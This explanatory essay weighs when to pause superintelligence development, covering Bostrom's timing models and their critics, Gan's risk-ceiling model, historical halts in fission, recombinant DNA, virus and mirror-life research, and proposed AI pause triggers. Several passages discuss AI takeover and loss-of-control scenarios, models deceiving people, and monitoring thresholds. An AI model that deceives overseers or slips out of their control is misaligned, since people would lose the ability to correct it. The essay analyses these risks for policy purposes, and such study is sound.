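In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, while opponents often compare it to Russian roulette. He chooses surgery because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of the causes, including ageing. He considers longer lives its main benefit. He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people alive now, and leaves future generations for later work.

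He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live for about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. This figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

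The calculation also depends only on average life expectancy. Killing 97 out of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years would raise that average slightly, but hardly anyone would think it acceptable. Bostrom doesn't recommend a policy based on this model, and in later versions he gives less weight to each extra year of an already long life.

In his second model, people can wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

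| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The reductions in risk are relative, so a 10% reduction lowers a 50% risk to 45%. Waits are short if safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

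The waiting times come from the formula

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk now, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are people's yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. Suppose p is 50% and falls by 10% a year. In the first year of waiting, the risk from the launch falls by 5 percentage points, while about 2.5% of people die of other causes, so the wait is worthwhile. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19%. Another year would reduce it by only about 2 points, which no longer makes up for the deaths, so Bostrom's planner goes ahead with almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

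Other assumptions change this wait moderately. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the wait becomes 11.3 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years.

The average hides a conflict between young and old. In the same case, the formula gives a delay of nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left to live and about four months for someone with 10. Bostrom argues that policy-makers who give priority to the worst-off should therefore launch sooner, since the old and the sick have the least to lose and may not survive a long wait.

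In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that patients decide for themselves whether to have surgery, while Bostrom's planner decides for everyone and counts only the length and quality of their lives. Some people don't want to live for centuries, and many want their children to inherit a world they recognise. Another reader objected that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the superintelligence. Including them would lower the acceptable risk.

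A third objection was that medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that this would be a reason to wait longer. If people could expect another 200 years of life anyway, his formula would give a wait of 24 years instead of 9.4.

### Do people who don't exist yet count?

The most serious disagreement is about future generations. If everyone dies, nobody will be born later, and Bostrom's model doesn't count that as a loss. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* did count it, and argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. If humanity could last a billion years, for example, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save ten million years in expectation, far more than a century lost to waiting.

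Even a modest concern for future generations, short of counting them equally with people now alive, can lead to a very different answer from Bostrom's. Suppose extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, because of all the lives that would never happen. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, then by a rough calculation waiting is worthwhile until the risk is about 2%. That takes nearly 30 years, three times as long as the wait without the extra weight on extinction.

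The danger of a technology doesn't justify waiting forever, because humanity might die out for other reasons in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder weighed this background risk against the risk of launching superintelligence. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when waiting longer would raise the chance of a safe launch only as fast as the background risk lowers the chance of surviving until then. If other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, even someone who cared only about humanity's survival would stop waiting after about 38 years, when the risk of launching had fallen to about 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble. He also warned that selfish developers might respond to better safety techniques by launching sooner, which would cancel some of the benefit.

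In the LessWrong discussion, one critic compared leaving out future people to advising someone who doesn't mind killing others to get what he wants. On this view, the moral assumption determines the answer before the calculation starts. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, which he calls "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. In *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, a reader complained that Jones's model leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so overvalues gambles that risk it.

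Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view isn't his final position and that he was working out one part of a more complicated morality. He also thinks the view describes actual politics better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live, since governments spend far more on today's citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. Some philosophers do hold the view, because they see no duty to create happy people.

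The critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any. They are right about this. Someone who thinks creating more people has no value can accept Bostrom's waiting times, at least on this point, but anyone who would be sorry to see humanity end, even if everyone now alive had a long and happy life first, should treat those times as too short.

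### A ceiling on danger and a deadline for delay

Bostrom and Jones each imagine a planner who can choose any amount of delay. A government worried about foreign competitors may want to promise that the danger will never exceed a certain level and that development will not fall too far behind. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out when such a government can keep both promises.

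His numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The government allows at most 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. It also caps the combined hazard from three companies at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each company.

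Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can be above 1. This one means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month.) The rest is a short calculation:

1. The hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, since 2.82 / 0.0492 ≈ 57.
2. Researchers must therefore halve it about 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is about 57.
3. If the developers devote all their computing power to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months.
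4. The work takes at least 17.2 months, which is less than the 30 available.

If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, each halving takes longer. At 0.57 (17.2/30) of the assumed productivity, the work takes the full 30 months. Below that level, the government can't keep both promises, however it divides the time between research and development.

Meeting this condition isn't enough, because the developer also has to build the new models. Gan proposes that the developer spend the first 12 months on safety research alone and then follow the original 18-month plan a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the developer can then keep to the plan with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Gan can't say whether any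 policy would work if that figure is between 0.57 and 0.69.

At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe under this policy is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, and receive nothing for the first 30 months. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, a version with 7.5 months of initial research loses only 4.1% of the five-year value and has the same 8% risk.

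Gan doesn't put risk and services on the same scale, but the earlier models can help compare them. None of the limits in the table based on Jones's approach reaches 75%, even when AI doubles people's remaining years. Only an assumption like Bostrom's 1,400 years would make the full-speed plan better than no AI at all, and even then a one-year delay that removed most of the danger would be better.

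These inputs are forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Gan inferred a figure from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict safety rules would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, which he treated as the effect of a 12-month pause. He acknowledges that others give much lower risks. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 25% and the ceiling and the productivity of research stayed the same, the calculation above would give about 10 months of safety work, and research would need to be only 0.35 times as productive as assumed.

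A monthly ceiling on the hazard also allows more total danger than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months, H would be 1.48 and the chance of catastrophe 77%, slightly worse than at full speed. The 8% is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end. Someone who wants to limit the total danger should therefore limit H itself.

### Pause early or pause late?

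Gan's policy puts the pause at the start, whereas Bostrom recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing before its full release. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest just after superintelligence becomes possible, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their work. Progress will slow once the easiest problems are solved, so the best pause is usually between a few months and a few years.

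Pausing early has two advantages in Gan's scenario. The first model has a state hazard of only about 0.002 a month, so waiting a year with it adds less than 0.03 to H, and what researchers learn during that year protects people from every later model. If the developer moves its computing power from building new models to safety research, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, but a late pause can do more harm than good. This happens after some point between months 15 and 17, depending on how much computing power goes to safety, because waiting with the newest model is then too dangerous and there are few steps left to make safer.

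Bostrom could reply that early research may be less useful. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. An immediate pause is still best. If instead half of what researchers learn early becomes obsolete by the end, the best time to start the pause moves to about month 2, but the gain is negligible. A long wait is worthwhile only if both assumptions hold. The best time is then about month 9, and the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

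They also differ about what happens during the pause. Bostrom's model mostly treats the launch as the dangerous moment, so a finished system that nobody has released adds no risk. He also considers a world in which near-superintelligent AI doubles the death rate before the launch, and finds that this shortens the best pause only modestly. In Gan's model, the newest AI is dangerous every month it exists, and the danger is enormous late in the scenario. A late pause therefore makes sense only if developers can contain a system while they study it.

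Even a pause in which nobody learns anything can change the danger, because computing power may keep growing. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause of this kind at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, because the developer returns with more computing power and spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models. The result assumes, however, that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the step hazard per month. If faster progress makes mistakes disproportionately more likely, the rush after the pause could make catastrophe more likely than it would have been without one.

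## What happened when scientists did stop?

The physicists who worried about setting fire to the air, or destroying the Earth with a collider, did their calculations and went ahead. In other cases, scientists or their funders have held back. Nuclear physicists kept papers on fission secret, biologists postponed experiments with recombinant DNA, the American government stopped funding some research on dangerous viruses, and biologists have proposed never building a "mirror" bacterium.

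### Fission, 1939–46

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began to worry about nuclear explosives in 1933, before anyone knew how to make them. He realised that if a neutron could make an atomic nucleus release two more neutrons, each could do the same to another nucleus, and this chain reaction might release enormous energy. The historian Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists found the idea unworkable and disliked secrecy in science. Szilard predicted in 1935 that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late, which is the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later.

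In January 1939 physicists learned that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, but nobody yet knew whether the split released new neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi wanted to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

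On 2 February Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was the only other one doing similar experiments. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would cable if American physicists decided to withhold their results. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot's group assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea. In March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

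Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing independently. German troops had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Szilard and his friends then devised a scheme that required little sacrifice from physicists. Authors would still send their papers to journals, to establish who discovered what first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Several leading British physicists supported the scheme, and so did Niels Bohr, though he doubted it would work.

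In April Joliot cabled that he would publish. His group believed in open science, expected industrial reactors long before bombs, and needed to be first in order to raise money. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact whose only known backers were two refugees. They complained in the cable that an American news service had already reported related work. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, instead attributes the decision to a letter that an American journal had printed before all the Americans joined. Later in April Joliot told Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but thought it could work only if it included every laboratory able to study the question.

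By then his group had sent off an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

American physicists did keep the secret the following year, after war had broken out in Europe. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to withhold one that suggested a way to make plutonium. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had described, not having seen its connection with bombs. Their colleagues protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him any doubtful paper on fission. A committee of scientists decided which ones to hold back. Nobody had to take part, but Smyth reports complete cooperation.

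The secrecy lasted until after the war. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) reports that in March 1946 the editor of the *Physical Review* asked other physicists whether it was prudent to print the papers he had held back. One replied that further delay would only obstruct research. That April, the journal published the two papers announcing the discovery of plutonium, which it had received early in 1941.

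It is hard to tell whether the secrecy made any difference. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper at the idea of keeping the figure secret, but a senior colleague persuaded him to do it. German physicists measured a much higher absorption in graphite, a form of carbon, and relied instead on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

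*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) makes that less likely. By its corrected figures, the best German graphite contained roughly two to five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity as the American kinds. American manufacturers made graphite from an exceptionally pure petroleum coke, and Germany had nothing like it. Werner Heisenberg, a leading German physicist, had also predicted in 1939 almost exactly the figure that Fermi later kept secret. Publishing that figure might have made the Germans look harder for pure carbon, but it would not have supplied them with any.

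Secrecy may even have helped another rival, the Soviet Union. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) relied mostly on papers published abroad when he proposed military uses for chain reactions. A year later, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear physics had vanished from foreign journals, inferred that the West was building a bomb, and urged Stalin to build one too.

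The physicists only ever halted publication. Many of those who kept the secret went on to build the bomb.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg put the experiment off.

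By 1974 such experiments had become much easier. In July Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. They admitted that they had little data and were judging by potential rather than demonstrated harm. Nobody is known to have ignored the request.

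The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Biologists would do riskier experiments in more tightly sealed rooms and use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this advice into rules for the researchers it funded.

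Biologists learned more after the halt than during it. In one test, researchers in a maximum-security laboratory gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. The virus infects mice very easily, but the bacteria almost never passed it on. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1979 as such results came in, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special precautions.

Judging by the outcome, the halt was probably unnecessary, but it delayed only two kinds of experiment, by less than a year. The rules that followed hindered research more. In 1978 a Harvard team took its attempt to copy the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England because the rules required maximum containment. Even so, human insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982.

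The scientists were giving up little money. Oh Se-jung, a physicist and former president of Seoul National University, made this point in the Korea JoongAng Daily in September 2026, when he doubted that AI companies would show the same restraint. Genentech, which developed the insulin, was founded a year after the conference. The organisers had also promised their colleagues a meeting within months, so they weren't asking anyone to give up a career.

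### Dangerous viruses, 2012–25

The gain-of-function research that worries people makes a virus more infectious or more deadly to learn how it might cause a pandemic. In 2011, teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The following January, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause to explain their work to the public. The pause lasted a year, and they resumed once several governments had reviewed their safety rules.

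In October 2014 the American government imposed a longer halt by stopping funding for gain-of-function experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. That summer, dozens of workers at a government laboratory had possibly been exposed to live anthrax, and somebody had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research, but both showed that serious mistakes happen even in good laboratories. The halt initially stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them.

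During the pause, the NIH commissioned a study of the risks and benefits from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. Its analysts could tell which experiments were riskier than others, but they couldn't reliably estimate how often an accident would infect somebody, because laboratories kept poor records of human error. The pause ended in December 2017 without that estimate. The government replaced it with a special review for the most dangerous proposals, and only a handful of projects went through it over the next few years.

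The pause therefore produced a procedure and a clearer account of what people did not know. Three years was long enough to start collecting data on accidents, but nobody had made better data a condition for resuming. The pause also applied only to research funded by the American government.

Covid-19 then led to an unresolved dispute about whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until officials had written a stricter policy. The order replaced a policy that was due to take effect the next day. The NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer, including work on tuberculosis, and some of the scientists protested that their experiments did not make anything more dangerous. The new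 policy was due in early September, but officials missed the deadline, which could prolong the suspension.

### A halt before there is anything to halt

Many molecules in living things are "handed", meaning they differ from their mirror images as a left glove differs from a right one. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules.

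In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off their normal defences. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably also fail to attack it. The scientists thought it would take at least a decade to build one. They proposed that funders refuse to support the work unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe, but wanted research on mirror molecules to continue. Some of them had been trying to make mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up that line of research.

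Sceptics answered that a mirror bacterium would starve because most of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. The scientists had considered this, and pointed out that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness and that an engineer could alter the bacterium to use more nutrients. Researchers also disagree about where to stop. A mirror ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins) would help chemists produce drugs, but it would also be a big step towards a mirror cell. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium in 2025, though its recommendations are not binding.

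The halt on mirror bacteria is about as early as anyone can act on the Collingridge dilemma. Nobody had a mirror bacterium in 2026, so there were no customers or industry to oppose the halt. The evidence is reasoning from ordinary biochemistry, and other biologists can check each step. Building the organism to see what happens would be the accident the halt is meant to prevent, but biologists can test some of the steps safely, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, which can't reproduce.

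### Were the alarms usually false?

Four cases are too few to show whether people stop too often or too rarely. The European Environment Agency collected many more in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, whose two volumes appeared in 2001 and 2013. They describe about thirty hazards, such as asbestos, leaded petrol and overfishing, and in most cases people failed to stop when they should have. For example, a British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last kind of asbestos in 1999.

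Critics replied that the agency had left out the false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined this complaint in the second volume, using a review they had published with a colleague in 2007. They had searched the literature for claims that regulators had acted against a minor or nonexistent danger, and found 88 cases. They accepted only four as false alarms: the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, a corn disease in the early 1970s and the American swine flu scare of 1976. In some of the other 84, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. In others, regulators had never acted, the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or a measure against one risk had increased another.

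The 88 cases are a collection of disputed alarms, not a sample of all warnings, so they don't show that 95% of alarms are true. The category of unsettled questions also favours caution, because a harmless technology that regulators stop early may stay in it for good. The review is good evidence that critics have exaggerated some of their examples, but it can't show how many useful products warnings prevented.

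Swine flu is also an odd example of too much restraint, because the false alarm led the American government to use a technology too quickly. It hurriedly vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine appears to have caused a rare paralysis in a few hundred of them.

### What restraint has cost

The best evidence of harm from a halt comes from nuclear power. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany shut eight of its reactors almost at once and closed the last three in 2023. The economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha compared the electricity Germany produced with what it would have produced if the reactors had kept running. In 2019 they estimated that the replacement, mostly coal, had caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year through air pollution. Even the highest estimates of Germany's savings from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste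 were much less than the cost of those deaths.

That harm came from replacing reactors with coal. A country that replaced them with wind and solar power would have lost money but few lives. The American case is harder to judge. In 1973 officials expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but it supplied only about a fifth. Supporters of nuclear power blame increasingly strict regulation, but demand for electricity also grew more slowly than expected and many projects ran far over budget.

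Genetically modified crops raise a similar dispute. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and the World Trade Organization later ruled that it had delayed approvals unduly. In 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that the crops on the market were more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones. Europeans had plenty of other food, so the delay did them little harm.

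Delay may have done much more harm in poor countries. Scientists announced golden rice, which contains a source of vitamin A, in 2000. A lack of the vitamin blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, and many of them die. The Philippines approved the rice for farmers only in 2021, and a court there stopped it in 2024. The economists Wesseler and Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay, assuming that the rice was ready and that farmers would have grown it. But Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeders had struggled for years to make it yield as much as ordinary varieties, so campaigners against the rice can be blamed for only part of the delay.

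### A record of failed prophecies

In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023) argues that people who predict catastrophe have usually been wrong. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. The head of the Smithsonian Institution expected three quarters of animal species to be extinct by 2000, and a geologist thought a peak in oil production around 2022 might bring war and even human extinction. Bailey concludes that people should discount warnings about AI and keep learning by trial and error.

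He chose these forecasts because they failed, just as the European agency chose most of its cases because the warnings were right. The forecasts also differ in how badly they failed. Ehrlich's was simply wrong. Russell gave humanity a one-in-four chance, so survival counts against him without refuting him. Suppose that in 1963 somebody thought it equally likely that Russell was right and that the true chance of extinction was only 5%. After humanity survived, the probability that Russell had been right would be

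0.25 / (0.25 + 0.95) ≈ 0.21

or about 21%, down from 50%. Even that overstates the evidence, since nobody would be alive to record a correct forecast of extinction. Some warnings also prevent what they predict. Fear of nuclear war, for example, was one reason for the treaties that made it less likely.

A record of false alarms is still a reason to expect the next alarm to be false. But even if only one serious warning in 20 turns out to be right, a halt can be worthwhile when the possible loss is large enough.

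### What did the successful halts have in common?

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected cases of abandoned and delayed technologies in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Countries began or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which ended without a weapon. The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust" and several space-based missile defences. Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for some 250 years. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

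Maas thinks people underestimate how often people stop developing a technology, because weapons that were never built are less well known. They also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, which is sometimes true. He accepts that cost, doubts about feasibility and disputes between officials explain many of his cases, but in a few, people held back because of the danger, a treaty or public pressure.

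Those few cases matter most for deciding whether people can give up something valuable because it is dangerous. An air force that abandons a heavy, expensive aircraft has not given up much. Nuclear weapons are better evidence because several countries could have built them and did not, though many of those countries had an ally's protection.

According to Maas, restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to develop, its reward was uncertain, and it yielded no profitable products along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. Most of this fits the scientists' halts too. There was little money to lose in 1974, and there is little now in mirror life. They also had gatekeepers. In 1940 nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, and in 1976 and 2014 the government could withhold grants. Szilard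 had no such gatekeeper in Paris in 1939, and one laboratory's refusal defeated his scheme.

### How far do these cases apply to AI?

These cases are well known because people found them instructive, and nobody has a list of the halts that scientists considered and rejected. Even if all four scientific halts counted as successes, they would prove little, since a method that fails half the time still succeeds four times in a row about 6% of the time. We also can't know what would have happened without the halts. Perhaps Berg's bacteria would have been harmless without any precautions, and perhaps Germany could not have built a graphite reactor whatever Fermi published.

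The cases are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting success.

| Case | What AI has in common with it | What AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fission | A few leading groups, military value and distrust between countries | A single channel, like the *Physical Review*, through which nearly all results must pass |
| Recombinant DNA | Leading researchers who raise the alarm about their own field | Low commercial stakes, and a short list of experiments to avoid |
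| Gain-of-function research | Accidents that can spread far beyond the laboratory, and disputes about which work is dangerous | Dependence on public grants |
| Mirror life | Experts who fear an irreversible disaster from something that nobody has built yet | An absence of products and customers, and a mechanism that outsiders can check step by step |

AI also lacks most of the conditions on Maas's list. Each new model can earn money long before anyone builds a system that might be catastrophic, and no single institution owns the field. But AI has been held up before. Maas mentions that in the early 1990s DARPA, the American defence research agency, cancelled a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. He also suggests that neural networks, the basis of today's models, may have lost decades because earlier computers and funding favoured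 a different approach. Limits on computing hardware might again hold AI back, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

Several AI developers paused parts of their own work in 2026 despite the cost, so money doesn't always prevent a pause. Matching the precision of the 1974 letter may be harder. A biologist who read it could tell whether it applied to her because she knew which DNA she was about to put into which bacterium. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, so they can't as easily list the experiments to avoid.

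## What should trigger a halt in AI development, and what should end it?

Without a list of experiments to avoid, people who want to halt AI development need another trigger, such as a date, event or measurement, to start the halt. They also need an exit condition that must be met before work resumes.

A good trigger is one that people can observe early enough to act before the harm happens. The exit condition has to be achievable, or the pause is effectively a ban. The table sorts the main proposals, and the pauses that companies have carried out, by trigger and exit condition.

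| Rule | Trigger | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (open letter, 2023) | A date | At least six months pass |
| Ban on superintelligence (public statement, 2025) | None, because it starts at once | Scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and the public strongly supports it |
| Capability thresholds | A model reaches a certain level of ability | The developer has safeguards to match |
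| Limits on computing power for research | AI can do nearly all programming | Regulators adjust the limits as they learn |
| Waiting period for new models | A more capable model finishes training | A fixed time passes |
| Monthly risk cap | The estimated risk exceeds the cap | The estimate falls below it |
| Pause after an incident | A model escapes its developer's controls | The developer trusts its new safeguards |

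### A date or a proof

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. None of the leading laboratories announced a pause.

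Anyone can tell when a fixed period is over, but it ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is probably right that researchers would have learned little about today's dangers from those models. But setting up outside auditors and shared rules doesn't require a capable model to study, and companies were still arranging both in late 2026.

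In October 2025, the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Its signatories want the ban to stay in place until there is both "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in."

A ban on training superintelligent models would come before the harm, but inspectors would find it hard to apply. Developers would probably train such a model much as they train ordinary ones, so nobody could be sure beforehand which training run would produce it. A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to check, because developers have to set aside the computers in advance. The limit would need regular revision, since better methods let developers do more with the same computers.

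Scientists may never reach that consensus, because experts' estimates of the danger are so far apart. The signatories could answer, as Jonas might have, that nobody should build something that may kill everyone while experts disagree this much. They would then have to accept that their ban might be permanent. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have already written a bill for a permanent ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

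Public support is just as hard to establish. OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits of AI systems, but said they did not yet know how to arrange this. A legislative vote would be a cruder condition, but everyone would know whether it had been met.

### Thresholds set in advance

Several AI companies have safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each one requires. A test showing that a model has one of these abilities triggers a halt, and working safeguards end it. A company that sets both conditions in advance will find it harder to rationalize an exception when it has a valuable model to sell.

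A company can change its own framework. Anthropic published its first framework in 2023 and pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it removed the pledge, so it no longer promises to stop when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. A company's threshold is useful as a plan, but outsiders can't rely on it if the company can withdraw it.

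The threshold also has to leave time to act. Suppose the length of the tasks that a model can complete doubles every four months, and new safeguards take eight months to build. A company that starts work only when its models reach the dangerous level will be eight months late. Because task length doubles twice in that time, the company has to set the threshold at a quarter of the dangerous level, which requires knowing where that level is. According to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, there is no agreed measure of how far AI may surpass people before it should be restricted, and no common way to decide whether a model is safe to help train its successor.

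On 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think that even a system that shares human aims could slip out of control if nobody could understand it. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. At each of a series of industry-wide thresholds, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before going further. For the first, they would have to show that they could reliably monitor what their models were doing.

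Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so a lower figure is better. Developers can measure perplexity during training, an advantage over tests that they run only on a finished model. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, cites OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some gains, such as those from models that reason step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the figures that OpenAI has published. Perplexity is also an odd measure of how far a model has surpassed people, because people seldom need to guess the next word in a text.

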